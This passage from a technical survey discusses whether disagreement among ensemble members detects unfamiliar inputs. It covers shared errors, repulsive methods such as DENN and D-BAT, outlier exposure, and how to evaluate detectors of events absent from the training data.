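Here *r*²(*x*) is the uncertainty of a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method for fitting curves. *D* is the number of hidden units, *N* is the number of training examples, and *s* measures the size of the fitted function and is the same for every *x*. With six examples, going from 200 hidden units to 2,000 divides the variance by about ten, even though the training data are the same. The ranking of inputs by variance doesn't change, as with α in the linear example.

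With ReLU units, the normal assumption and the proportionality both fail. In a test with six examples and 200 ReLU units, Dern and colleagues found that the ensemble's variance and the Gaussian process's uncertainty differed substantially across the input range. They recommend caution with ensembles in safety-critical settings, although the test does not show which of the two would better warn of unfamiliar inputs. The theory also does not cover networks that train their hidden units, as ordinary networks do. Some evidence suggests that the conclusion still holds for them. Dern and colleagues cite experiments from 2022 in which an ensemble of four image networks made predictions similar to those of one network four times as wide, on both familiar and unfamiliar images.

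Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, also found that disagreement shrinks as models grow. He first considered groups of networks whose predictions are averaged. If single networks make independent predictions with a variance of 0.34 at some input, the averages of groups of 64 have a variance of only 0.0053. The groups agree much more than the networks do only because averaging hides the disagreement inside each group.

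Kirsch confirmed this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10. He divided them into groups and varied the group size from one network to twelve. As the groups grew, the disagreement between them on photographs of house numbers fell sharply. The AUROC for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs also fell, but only modestly.

Kirsch then trained ensembles of ten small networks on handwritten digits and varied the networks' width. Wider networks were about as accurate but disagreed less on digits, clothing and house numbers alike. The AUROC for detecting clothing still rose slightly with width, because the order of the scores had, if anything, improved. A study by another group, which he cites, found that detection became much worse with width when the networks were trained on CIFAR-10. A builder who switches to wider networks therefore has to recalculate the alarm's threshold and test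 again whether the alarm detects anything.

Kirsch suggests that a wide network acts as an ensemble internally, because it averages over many units. To test this, he searched one wide network for ten subsets of its weights that each still classified digits well. These ten subnetworks disagreed about as much as an ensemble of ten separately trained networks. This result fits the idea but, as he acknowledges, does not prove it. The ensemble of subnetworks was worse at detecting clothing than the original network when he scored both by the entropy of their predictions.

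### Errors that members share

A simple identity separates the part of an error that disagreement reveals from the part that it hides. For any set of numerical predictions,

average squared error of the members = squared error of their average + variance

The five members predicted −0.4, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3 for the unseen part of the two-peaked curve. Their average is 0.5 and their variance is 0.34. The squared error of the average is 0.49 if the true value is 1.2, and 6.25 if the true value is 3. The variance is the same in both cases because it does not depend on the true value.

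The members' average squared error cannot be smaller than their variance, so high variance means that at least some members are wrong. When variance is low, the members can still all be wrong if they make the same mistake.

*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) describes an ensemble with this problem. Ten networks learned to reproduce simulated crashes of a bumper beam. On held-out simulations, nine of the networks had almost identical average errors, between 2.45% and 2.50%, and the tenth had an error of 6.69%. The ensemble was accurate, but its uncertainty bands were "severely overconfident". The test used only five held-out simulations, all of a familiar kind. Shared errors could easily be larger on unfamiliar ones.

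Averaging many members cancels their individual errors but leaves the errors they share. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, simulated classifiers in which each member's score combined the correct signal, an error common to all members and an error of its own. With many members, the common error caused most of the remaining mistakes.

They then supposed that human reviewers could check 10% of the cases. In all 40 settings, the reviewers would find more mistakes if they chose cases by the entropy of the averaged prediction rather than by disagreement, with a gap of 13 to 65 percentage points. In 40% of the simulated cases, called shifted, the members' individual errors could vary more than usual. When these errors varied six times as much as usual, the gap grew from 13 points with 3 members to 57 with 50.

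Bernardino and Aparicio also prove that a larger ensemble makes shifted cases easier to recognise from the spread of the scores. Disagreement can thus be a good sign of novelty, which is useful for a black swan alarm, even when it is a poor guide to mistakes. But the simulation assumes that novelty makes members differ more. It used no real networks, and the beam example shows that the assumption can fail.

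### Features that a classifier never needed

Li and colleagues give a reason why many networks might overlook the same novelty. Training rewards a classifier for telling its known classes apart, so it may never develop features that would separate those classes from anything else.

A network trained to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy was then shown dogs. Its internal features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats. Separating cats from airplanes and trucks requires features such as fur or ears, which dogs also have. A detector that measured how far an image's features were from those of the training classes had an AUROC of 0.537 on dogs, barely better than guessing.

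An ensemble does not remove this difficulty. All its members train on the same three classes, and each can reach a low loss without distinguishing dogs from cats. The alarm depends on some members happening to respond to dogs differently from the others because they started from different weights.

Perhaps the useful features do exist and existing detectors fail to use them. To check, Li and colleagues extracted features from four networks trained on ImageNet, both for familiar images and for images from new classes. They then trained a simple linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on labelled examples of both. A real detector would not have labelled examples from the new classes. On the harder collections, even the oracle could not clearly separate held-out familiar images from new ones. Li and colleagues count the oracle's errors as unavoidable for any detector that uses those features.

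That is slightly too strong, since a more complicated classifier might separate some images that a linear one cannot. The test also examined one network at a time, and the combined features of several networks might contain more information. Still, the oracle had labelled examples of the novelty it had to detect, which a black swan alarm would not have.

In the same experiment, Li and colleagues found that much of the remaining error came from features that did not help distinguish the new images from familiar ones. When they used the new images to choose the most relevant combinations of features, the AUROC of a standard distance-based detector rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. The best choice for one collection of new images made detection worse on others, so a builder who has only familiar data cannot tell which features to keep.

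Larger networks reduced both problems, but slowly. The largest network tested had been trained on images from across the internet, and its oracle still had an error above 5% on a set of new classes similar to those in ImageNet.

### Uncertain about the label, or about the image

A detector can instead use the network's uncertainty about the class. Li and colleagues argue that this doesn't measure whether an image is unfamiliar. A network can be unsure how to label a familiar image, and it can confidently mislabel an unfamiliar one.

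For the first kind of failure, Li and colleagues used ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes. Networks were much more uncertain about these than about other photographs from the same collection. Uncertainty scores distinguished the multi-class photographs from photographs of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Ensembles can partly solve this problem with mutual information, which excludes ambiguity that appears in every member's prediction. Mutual information works less well if each member predicts just one of the objects in the photograph, because the members will then disagree about a familiar image.

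Mutual information does not help detect an unfamiliar image that every member confidently gives the same label. On images from the "Striped" category of a collection of texture photographs, all the uncertainty scores that Li and colleagues tested did about as well as guessing, because the networks were no less confident about stripes than about familiar photographs. Across 14 networks and several collections, such scores had an average FPR@95 of more than 60%, so on average they accepted most of the unfamiliar images as familiar.

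The failure also occurs with text. Li and colleagues tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It was 96% accurate on its own dataset. On sentence pairs from another dataset for the same task, its FPR@95 was above 95%, no better than guessing. On pairs of questions and sentences from a different task, it was above 92%. The first result may be harmless, because the model doesn't need to flag pairs from the new dataset if it still judges them correctly, but the second is more worrying.

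Li and colleagues also object to using epistemic uncertainty itself for detection. They trained the last layer of a network to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks, and approximated the probability distribution over its weights. As they added training data, the distribution narrowed and detection of new classes got worse, approaching that of a single network. With unlimited data, the distribution would shrink to a point, leaving no epistemic uncertainty about the weights even though there would still be unfamiliar images.

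In Young's coin example, by contrast, epistemic uncertainty never falls, however much ordinary data there is. The two results are compatible because they involve different sets of possibilities. Young's set includes two worlds that differ only in the unseen region, so we cannot tell from ordinary data which one is real. In the experiment with three classes, every possible set of weights divides images among airplanes, dogs and trucks, with no option for anything else, and enough data determine the best set.

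### Mistakes that separately built systems share

Systems from different companies might make more varied mistakes than the members of a deep ensemble, which share a design, a dataset and a training procedure. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on the models behind chatbots and similar tools, using data from two public leaderboards. The data covered 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and 349 models' answers to about 12,000 questions.

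They looked at questions that two models both answered wrongly, and counted how often the models chose the same wrong answer.

| Models compared | Same wrong answer, average of all pairs | If models chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|
| 71 | 60% | 33% |
| 349 | 42% | 13% |

An alarm that went off whenever two models disagreed would therefore miss about 60% of their joint mistakes in the first group. In an extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

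Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, shared more mistakes. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and design. If that pattern continues, replacing the members of a mixed ensemble with more accurate ones will reduce the number of mistakes, but the disagreement alarm will miss a larger share of those that remain.

The comparison with random choice probably overstates the problem. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even systems with nothing in common would often choose the same one. Some agreement among the most accurate models may also come from mistakes in the answer key. The study also tested models on exam questions rather than black swans. It still shows that ensemble members aren't necessarily independent just because different companies made them.

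Shared mistakes also affect tests that use one model's answers to grade another. When Kim and colleagues used a model's answers in place of the answer key, models weaker than that one scored too high, because the mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. Evaluating an ensemble against another network's labels carries the same risk.

### What defenders of ensembles can keep

Plain ensembles still do well in practice. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls them the "de facto gold standard", but adds that their advantage narrows when the individual members are well calibrated. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compared them with a single network, dropout and an ensemble whose members share most of their weights. Plain ensembles were the most accurate, the best calibrated and the best at separating CIFAR-10 photographs from images of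 house numbers. In the *probly* comparison, which used an ImageNet network, they ranked sixth of 24 methods at detecting images clearly different from ImageNet's, and first at deciding which ImageNet photographs to leave unclassified.

These results are a good reason to prefer an ensemble to a single network when the extra computation is acceptable. They do not show that the ensemble's disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty, because a score can rank inputs usefully even if its magnitude is wrong. The results are also averages, so a detector can have a respectable AUROC on a collection of textures and still accept nearly all the striped ones.

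Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, defend disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty without relying on a prior. Their method uses a version of the bootstrap that keeps every training example but gives each a random weight. It trains a network on each of many reweighted datasets and calculates the mutual information of the networks' predictions. They prove that the ratio of this estimate to the Bayesian epistemic uncertainty approaches 1 as the amount of data grows.

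One part of the estimate comes from reweighting the data, and the other from randomness in training, such as the starting weights. A plain ensemble captures only the second part. Jain and Bates measured both on four tasks.

| Task | Reweighting part, relative to training part | Rank correlation of plain ensemble with training part |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 11% | 0.94 |
| ImageNet photographs | 30% | 0.94 |
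| Skin lesions, 900 training images | 66% | 0.95 |
| News articles | 37% | 0.97 |

The training part of the estimate was larger every time, so a plain ensemble captured most of the total. With only 900 images, the plain ensemble missed a substantial share, and the full bootstrap would be worth considering there if the builder has enough compute. Jain and Bates trained an ensemble on each reweighted dataset, which for CIFAR-10 meant 25 ensembles of 25 networks.

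The proof assumes that some setting of the network's weights describes the world exactly, and that enough data would identify it. Jain and Bates acknowledge that both assumptions are doubtful for neural networks. The experiments also don't seem to match the proof. If the data identified the weights and training always found the best fit, every random start would lead to the same predictions, and the training part would be zero. But the training part is the larger part in all four tasks, and it is the part that a plain ensemble measures.

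For black swans, the assumption about identification matters most. Under it, epistemic uncertainty at every input shrinks in proportion to one over the number of examples. But in the coin example, ordinary data leave the uncertainty about region B unchanged. Jain and Bates's argument therefore supports using disagreement where the training data will eventually determine the answer, as with a rare breed that appears in the collection now and then, but not for a mode that never appears in the data.

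A Bayesian defence draws each member's starting weights from a stated prior and penalises the member for moving far from them. *Bayesian Inference with Anchored Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2018) points out that training can otherwise erase any trace of a network's random start, which makes it risky to treat that start as a draw from a prior. A common penalty on large weights makes this worse. In the linear example, it would shrink every member's *w*₂ to zero, and all the members would agree at (0, 1). Keeping each member close to its own starting weights instead preserves the spread in *w*₂.

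*Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2018) proves that such a procedure can recover the true posterior, the distribution that Bayes' rule gives once the data are known, if the prior and the information in the data both follow normal distributions. It also offers a practical approximation, which is exact for weights that the data carry no information about, such as *w*₂. Young accepts this point and applies the criticism to ensembles that omit these steps.

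With anchoring, the size of the disagreement measures the uncertainty that remains for someone who held that prior. In the coin example, half the members would predict 10% and half 90%, and their disagreement would be the correct 0.368 nats, provided the prior included the hidden coin. But in the beam example, a prior over linear models contains no model in which a beam snaps, so even the exact posterior has zero variance at (2, 0).

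## Training members to disagree outside the data

An ensemble that detects unfamiliar inputs by disagreement among its members will miss them if every member extrapolates the same way beyond the training data. One remedy is to reward the members during training for making different predictions there. *Handling Black Swan Events in Deep Learning with Diversely Extrapolated Neural Networks* introduced such a method, called DENN, in 2020.

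### The reference network and the penalty

DENN starts with an ordinary network *g*, the reference, which trains on the data until it fits them. Each member *f* then trains on the same data with an extra term in its loss:

loss = (1/*N*) Σ (*f*(*x*ᵢ) − *y*ᵢ)² + (λ/*m*) Σ exp(−(*f*(*x*′ⱼ) − *g*(*x*′ⱼ))² / 2σ²)

The first sum is the usual squared error over the *N* training examples. The second is a penalty summed over *m* repulsive locations *x*′, which are inputs without answers. Each of its terms is 1 if the member and the reference agree there and approaches 0 as their predictions move apart. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

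The kernel width σ determines how large a difference must be before the penalty becomes negligible. The penalty term is 0.61 at a gap of σ, 0.14 at 2σ and 0.011 at 3σ. Widening the gap further barely reduces the term, so the penalty pushes a member only about 3σ away, which is about 0.3 with σ = 0.1 and about 3 with σ = 1.

The penalty pushes each member away from the reference but not away from the other members. If the prediction is a single number, a member can only move above or below the reference, so members with the same σ may end up in one or two tight groups. In their curve-fitting experiment, Wabartha and colleagues therefore drew a separate σ for each member, between 0.001 and 0.316 on a logarithmic scale. They also considered making all members repel each other, but that would require training the members together.

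At each training step, the program takes a batch of examples and a batch of repulsive locations, computes both parts of the loss and adjusts the member's parameters. Because the reference is fixed, the members can train in parallel. They can instead train in sequence, with each finished member serving as the reference for the next. The penalty adds roughly one extra backward pass (the calculation of how each parameter affects the loss) per step. For a classifier, the usual classification loss replaces the squared error, and the penalty compares the two networks' class probabilities using cross-entropy.

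### Why a linear model can do both

Fitting the data and differing from the reference might seem to conflict. Wabartha and colleagues prove that they need not in a linear model with more weights than training examples. Let the weights ω₀ fit every example, and let *v* be a change to the weights that alters no prediction on the training inputs. Such changes make up the null space of the training inputs, which always contains more than zero when there are more weights than examples. The weights ω₀ + μ*v* then also fit every example, for any number μ. At a repulsive location *x*, their prediction is

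*x* · ω₀ + μ(*x* · *v*)

Unless *x* · *v* is zero, a large enough μ moves this prediction arbitrarily far from *g*(*x*). The penalty falls towards 0 while the error on the training data stays exactly 0.

In the earlier example, the only training input is (1, 0), with answer 1. Every weight vector (1, *c*) fits it, because the vectors (0, *c*) make up the null space. Suppose the reference has weights (1, 0) and the repulsive location is (0, 1). There the reference predicts 0, and a member with weights (1, *c*) predicts *c*. With σ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.61 at *c* = 0.1 and 0.011 at *c* = 0.3. In a plain ensemble, the spread at (0, 1) comes from the random starting weights. In DENN it depends mainly on σ, which the builder chooses.

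The repulsion also spreads to other inputs. A member with *c* = 0.3 differs from the reference by 0.9 at (2, 3). But every member predicts 2 at (2, 0), and a repulsive location there would have no effect, because (2, 0) is twice the training input. The proof's assumption of linearly independent inputs excludes this case. So if the first input is the load on a beam, a linear DENN cannot signal that the beam might snap under double the load, even if its builder suspects this and puts a repulsive location at (2, 0).

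Neural networks have more freedom because their predictions can curve between the two loads. The proof does not cover neural networks or more than one repulsive location, but Wabartha and colleagues expect networks to behave similarly because they usually have far more parameters than they need.

### Choosing the repulsive locations

The best repulsive locations would be inputs that could occur in practice but that the training distribution does not produce, and nobody has a list of these. Random inputs are a poor substitute in high dimensions because random pixels look like static, and members trained to disagree on static may not disagree on an unfamiliar street scene.

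Wabartha and colleagues instead adopted a method from Danijar Hafner and colleagues, who added noise to the training inputs. Some of the noisy copies fall just outside the data, in the hope that the members' disagreement there will continue further out. For images, the builder can also recolour pixels or use pictures from a similar dataset.

Other noisy copies fall inside the data, where the two parts of the loss conflict. Suppose a training example is also a repulsive location, both terms there have the same weight apart from λ, and the reference predicts the right answer. With λ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the total loss is lowest when the member's prediction is wrong by 0.28. With the same σ and λ below 0.02, it is lowest when the prediction is right. Neighbouring examples reduce this effect in a real network, but strong repulsion on familiar inputs can still make the network worse at its ordinary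 task.

### Ten points and a missing peak

The first experiment used the curve with two peaks, where all ten training inputs lie between −0.5 and 0. Wabartha and colleagues trained 50 small networks with DENN and compared them with 50 sampled functions from each of four other methods: an anchored ensemble, the bootstrap, the bootstrap with random priors, and Monte Carlo dropout. They plotted each method's average prediction with a band of up to three standard deviations on either side.

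Only DENN's band covered the second peak. The bands for anchoring, random priors and dropout stayed narrow to the right of zero at several settings. The bootstrap's band was slightly wider there, but it was also wide near the first peak, because each member trained without some of the data points. After a black swan joined the training data, DENN's members still disagreed farther out, unlike a plain ensemble's.

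DENN's networks had no data on the second peak, but the experiment's designers knew about it. The noise they added to the training inputs had a variance of 0.3 (a standard deviation of about 0.55). If the training inputs are evenly spread, about a third of the noisy copies fall to the right of zero, on the side of the missing peak.

The choice of σ also affects the band's width. As a rough calculation, suppose each member settles 3σ from the reference, half above and half below. With σ drawn from the range above, the members' standard deviation at the repulsive locations is about 0.28, so the band reaches 0.84 on either side of the reference. It would include a peak 0.8 above the reference but not one 2 above it, though the ten training points are compatible with both.

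A band can contain the truth without predicting it. For example, it can cover a peak even if none of the 50 networks predicts one there. Such a band is good enough for an alarm but gives a forecaster little idea of what will happen.

### Digits, letters and clothes

In the second experiment, Wabartha and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The repulsive locations were small pictures of clothes. The new test images came from notMNIST, which contains letters in various typefaces, and KMNIST, which contains handwritten Japanese characters.

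DENN classified 98.7% of familiar digits correctly, compared with 98.6% for a plain ensemble and 98.2% for an anchored one. On notMNIST, the average entropy of a single DENN member's prediction was 0.04, but the entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction was 1.56, so the members were very confident but contradicted each other. The difference, 1.52, is the mutual information, so nearly all the uncertainty was disagreement. If the figures are in nats, an entropy of 1.56 is about what an even split of members among five classes would give.

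The plain and random-prior ensembles were less uncertain than DENN on the new images. The anchored ensemble was slightly more uncertain than DENN both on the new images and on familiar digits, where uncertainty causes false alarms.

The test images were similar to images already used to develop the method. The researchers chose λ and σ by checking how well the uncertainty estimates separated digits from the handwritten characters in EMNIST, which include letters. They then tested the method on printed letters and another set of handwritten characters. DENN also used the pictures of clothes, which the plain ensemble did not.

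Outlier exposure, which trains a single network to be uncertain on selected outliers, is a fairer comparison. It used the same pictures of clothes and did best of all on the Japanese characters, but it was extremely confident on about half of the notMNIST images.

### A robot arm and a recoloured target

In the third experiment, networks used only camera images to control a simulated robot arm that had to reach a coloured target. They learned by imitating demonstrations. Since demonstrations can be expensive, the idea was to request a new one only when the members disagreed strongly about what to do.

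| Purpose | Target |
|---|---|
| Training | red sphere |
| Repulsive locations | green sphere |
| Choosing λ and σ | yellow sphere |
| Tests of novelty | blue sphere, red rectangle |

Wabartha and colleagues trained ten networks with each method. The plain ensemble was more confident about the blue sphere than about the red one it had trained on, so an alarm based on its disagreement would tend to go off for the wrong target. DENN was more uncertain about the blue sphere. Raising λ from 1 to 10 increased its uncertainty about both novel targets, but also about the familiar red sphere.

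The plain ensemble's failure is striking because a change of colour is so simple. DENN's success is less surprising, since its builders had trained it to disagree about one recoloured sphere and tuned it on another. They did make the test harder by choosing blue, which, unlike yellow, is not a mixture of red and green in the image's colour values. They suggest treating the new colour as a black swan, for instance by attaching a terrible penalty to it. By the definitions used so far it is a gray swan, because they knew of the change and could produce it at will.

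The red rectangle is a better test, because neither the repulsive nor the tuning images contained a new shape. DENN again outperformed the plain ensemble. Wabartha and colleagues believe that repulsion on colour changed how the networks represented the whole target, including its shape. If so, changing one feature might be enough to make members disagree about others, and builders would not have to anticipate every change. This is the paper's best evidence that repulsion also affects features the builder did not choose. But it comes from one task and one new shape, in a scene that was otherwise the same. An obstacle in the arm's path or a displaced camera would have been a bigger change.

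They acknowledge that DENN needs three separate datasets, for training, repulsion and tuning, which can be a problem when data are scarce.

### A version for walking robots

Some of the same researchers later adapted DENN to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) trained an ensemble of critics, networks that estimate how much reward a robot will collect after a given action. A consistent critic's estimate equals the next reward plus its slightly discounted estimate for the following step. Training pushes the critics to satisfy this equality on ordinary simulations, while the repulsive term pushes each critic to violate it on simulations with altered physics, such as a heavier robot. The method therefore needs no reference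 network.

In tests on a simulated four-legged "ant" with up to ten times its normal mass, this method consistently separated familiar from unfamiliar conditions over three rounds of training. Other methods worked in only some rounds or confused the two in every round.

Danesh and colleagues then used the disagreement to decide when a controller was ready for ANYmal-D, a real four-legged robot. They recorded ten runs of the robot under a safe controller and calculated the critics' disagreement on the recordings. For a controller trained with up to 1 kg added to or removed from the robot's body, the disagreement was above the threshold, so they did not deploy it. They widened the range to 3 kg, trained a little longer and recalculated the threshold, and the new controller passed. After similar preparation for different levels of friction, the robot completed every 60-second trial on concrete,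 carpet and terrazzo. It also carried a 3 kg payload.

The robot had trained for that payload, which was at the limit of the simulated range. The trials show that the accepted controller worked, but not that the rejected one would have failed. As Danesh and colleagues acknowledge, the check also depends on recordings that represent the conditions the robot will face, but no such recordings exist for a black swan.

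### Diversity from random starts

A penalty at chosen inputs makes DENN's members differ. Anchored ensembles instead start their members from different random weights and keep each member close to its own starting weights. In an ensemble with randomised priors, each member is the sum of a trainable network and a network with fixed random weights. The trainable network learns to make the sum fit the data, but the fixed networks still differ outside the data.

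In the linear example, both methods leave each member with a random second weight, so the members' predictions vary at (0, 1) without the need for repulsive locations. However, this spread cannot include anything that random networks almost never produce. Wabartha and colleagues object that it is unclear how to increase this kind of diversity, or how a given spread of weights affects the spread of predictions.

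*Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles provide reliable out-of-distribution uncertainty quantification* (de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues, 2023) describes another method, which penalises small weights as long as the members still fit the data. Builders often penalise large weights instead, which tends to make members alike. In the linear example, the method would push *c* away from zero in whichever direction *c* started.

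### Members that repel each other

In a repulsive deep ensemble, each training step moves a member towards a better fit and away from other members that resemble it. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, compared members' weights in some versions of the method and their predictions in others. Comparing weights can be misleading because two members can have very different weights and still compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the predictions.

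With a suitable form of repulsion, the ensemble provably approaches the exact Bayesian posterior as the number of members goes to infinity. Unlike DENN's spread, the spread of its predictions therefore has a clear meaning as Bayesian uncertainty, but only relative to a prior and only in that limit.

For ensembles trained on pictures of clothes and tested on digits, repelling predictions raised the AUROC of the disagreement score from 0.975 to at most 0.980. With CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers, it rose from 0.736 to at most 0.758. Switching a plain ensemble from disagreement to the entropy of its averaged prediction helped more on the same photographs, raising the AUROC to 0.843, higher than any repulsive ensemble reached with either score. Repelling predictions lowered the AUROC of the entropy score to about 0.79.

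### Repulsion on borrowed images

Training several whole networks together takes a lot of compute, so more recent methods often share most of the network and train only a separate last layer, or head, for each member. Heads that receive the same features and labels easily become alike, a problem that *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) calls "diversity collapse". The paper adds a training objective that makes the heads agree on familiar images and disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

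In *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*, Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024) tested which inputs to use for the repulsion. They attached ten heads to a trained network and made the heads' predictions repel each other on different sets of images. One set was training images cut into pieces and shuffled, which destroys the shapes of objects. Another was TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. The table gives the AUROC for detecting Places365 scenes and house numbers from the heads' disagreement.

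| Ensemble | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on scenes | Trained on CIFAR-100, tested on scenes | Trained on CIFAR-100, tested on house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five whole networks, no repulsion | 0.909 | 0.777 | 0.823 |
| Ten heads, no repulsion | 0.911 | 0.788 | 0.859 |
| Ten heads, repulsion on training images | 0.447 | 0.577 | 0.458 |
| Ten heads, repulsion on shuffled pieces | 0.859 | 0.813 | 0.861 |
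| Ten heads, repulsion on TinyImageNet | 0.916 | 0.824 | 0.943 |

Repulsion on the training images worked very badly. In two of the three columns the AUROC is below 0.5, so the heads tended to disagree more about familiar images than about new ones. Repulsion on shuffled image pieces needs no outside data. It helped with CIFAR-100 but hurt with CIFAR-10.

TinyImageNet helped in all three cases, and it helped most on house numbers, which look little like its photographs. This supports the idea that repulsion can carry over to other kinds of novelty. But Steger and colleagues warn that repulsion will not improve the uncertainty estimates if the chosen images do not cover the domain where people use the network.

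The heads add very little computation. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, found that such ensembles predicted faster than any other method in a comparison for small embedded processors. Five whole networks were still more accurate on familiar CIFAR-100 photographs, scoring 83.3% compared with 80.5% for the heads with TinyImageNet.

### Disagreeing on unlabelled inputs

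Sometimes a builder has examples of the new inputs but no labels for them, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, propose a method for this situation called D-BAT. A first network trains normally. A second fits the same training data but also trains to disagree with the first on the unlabelled inputs. For two classes, if the networks give class A the probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the penalty on each unlabelled input is

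−ln(*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + (1 − *p*₁)*p*₂)

If the first network gives A a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 1.71 when the second network also gives A 0.9, 0.69 when it gives A 0.5, and 0.20 when it gives A 0.1.

D-BAT is based on a worst-case argument. Without labels, nobody can measure the first network's error on the new inputs. But suppose the networks can represent a rule that labels both the training data and the new inputs correctly. That rule is one of the models that fit the training data, so the first network's error on the new inputs cannot exceed its largest possible disagreement with such a model. D-BAT trains the second network to come close to that maximum. This justification is stronger than DENN's, but training may not find the largest disagreement, and the networks may be unable to represent the correct rule, just as linear models cannot represent a snapping beam.

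D-BAT can also force a network to learn features it would otherwise ignore. Pagliardini and colleagues illustrate this with a crowned crane, which one network recognises by a single simple feature. If a different animal in the unlabelled images shares that feature, a second network that has to disagree with the first about that animal must recognise the crane by other features, such as its beak and red throat pouch.

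D-BAT offers a way around a problem that Li and colleagues identified. Their classifier for airplanes, cats and trucks never learned to tell dogs from cats, because its training task didn't require it. If D-BAT were given some unlabelled pictures of dogs, a second network would have to label cats as cats and dogs as something else, so it would have to use features that separate the two. However, someone would have to supply the dog pictures before training.

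DivDis, a similar method that Lee and colleagues developed in parallel in 2022, trains its predictors so that one predictor's answer on unlabelled target data reveals as little as possible about another's.

### What outlier exposure costs

Outlier exposure uses the same kind of borrowed data without an ensemble. It trains a single network with an extra loss term that is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability on the outliers, such as 10% each for ten classes. DENN instead trains its members to make confident predictions that contradict each other.

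Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure using a separate collection of photographs, TIN-597, as the outliers. Accuracy on familiar classes with a changed appearance fell by more than 10%, and accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs also fell. Detection improved for most of the new classes but not for handwritten digits, probably because they look so unlike the photographs.

"Detecting Black Swans with Neural Network Ensembles" also tests a network with an extra class for everything unfamiliar. The network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. The network had learned what resembles cups and skyscrapers, rather than what is new in general.

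DENN might have a similar drawback, since its members also train on outliers. Wabartha and colleagues found no drop in DENN's accuracy on familiar digits, but they didn't measure it on other inputs. Steger and colleagues found that repulsion made the heads' probabilities more reliable on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs but made little difference on corrupted CIFAR-100 ones. This is mildly encouraging, although probabilities can become more reliable without the answers becoming more accurate.

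### Newer tests

The rankings in the DENN paper are out of date. The classification rankings come from testing networks with two hidden layers on handwritten digits, against methods from 2019 or earlier. More recent tests use larger networks and harder images, but they evaluate methods related to DENN, not DENN itself.

In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026) attached 32 heads to a network trained on CIFAR-10. Their method gives each head a small hidden layer and penalises correlations among the hidden values on the training images, so it needs no outside data. They compared it with heads that had no penalty, heads whose weights had to point in different directions, and two detectors that do not use an ensemble. One of these, the nearest-neighbour detector, stores the internal features of all training images and flags an image whose features are far from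 the closest stored ones. In the table, "near" refers to photographs from similar collections, and "far" to digits, house numbers and textures.

| Detector | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | FPR@95, near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.887 | 0.934 | 43% |
| Highest class probability of the single network | 0.859 | 0.909 | 53% |
| Heads with uncorrelated hidden values | 0.858 | 0.912 | 66% |
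| Heads with different weights | 0.843 | 0.892 | 77% |
| Heads without a penalty | 0.812 | 0.858 | 90% |

Making the heads more diverse clearly helped, but the best version only matched the single network's confidence on AUROC and missed more of the near images. The nearest-neighbour detector performed better than both methods.

Detection sometimes got worse as diversity increased. When Gillis and colleagues raised the weight of the penalty, detection improved until the weight reached about 0.5. At a weight of 4, the heads were even more diverse, but the AUROC had fallen to 0.765 on near images and 0.833 on far ones. With a smaller network that was only 81% accurate, the penalty made the variance of ten heads' predictions on familiar images about 170 times as high as for heads that differed only in their weights, while the AUROC on near images fell from 0.644 to 0.591.

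## Evaluating a detector for events absent from the data

To test a black swan detector, someone has to choose the test events. If a team includes pictures of blizzards, it has already thought of them, so they are at most gray swans for that team. The test measures how well the detector finds these stand-ins, and whether it would also find a black swan depends on how closely the black swan resembles them.

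Thinking of an event in advance can make it much easier to detect. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) measured this with vision-language models, which score how well a picture matches a piece of text. The test images were 655 ImageNet photographs that had been mislabeled for years, such as a Denison barb, a small fish, labeled "electric ray". None of them shows anything from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The detector compares each photograph with the names of the 1,000 classes and with a second list of names for other things, and flags the photograph if too much of the match falls on the second list. The table gives averages over eight models.

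| Second list of names | New images missed (FPR@95) |
|---|---|
| none (best of seven other scores) | 77.8% |
| 5,000 words from a general dictionary | 74.6% |
| about 19,600 close relatives of the familiar classes, suggested by a language model | 58.6% |
| the true names of the new classes | 13.8% |

The models and photographs are the same in every row. Giving the best model the true names reduced its misses from 51% to 6%. So the models could recognise most of the new things once someone had named them, but nobody can name a black swan in advance.

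### The standard protocol

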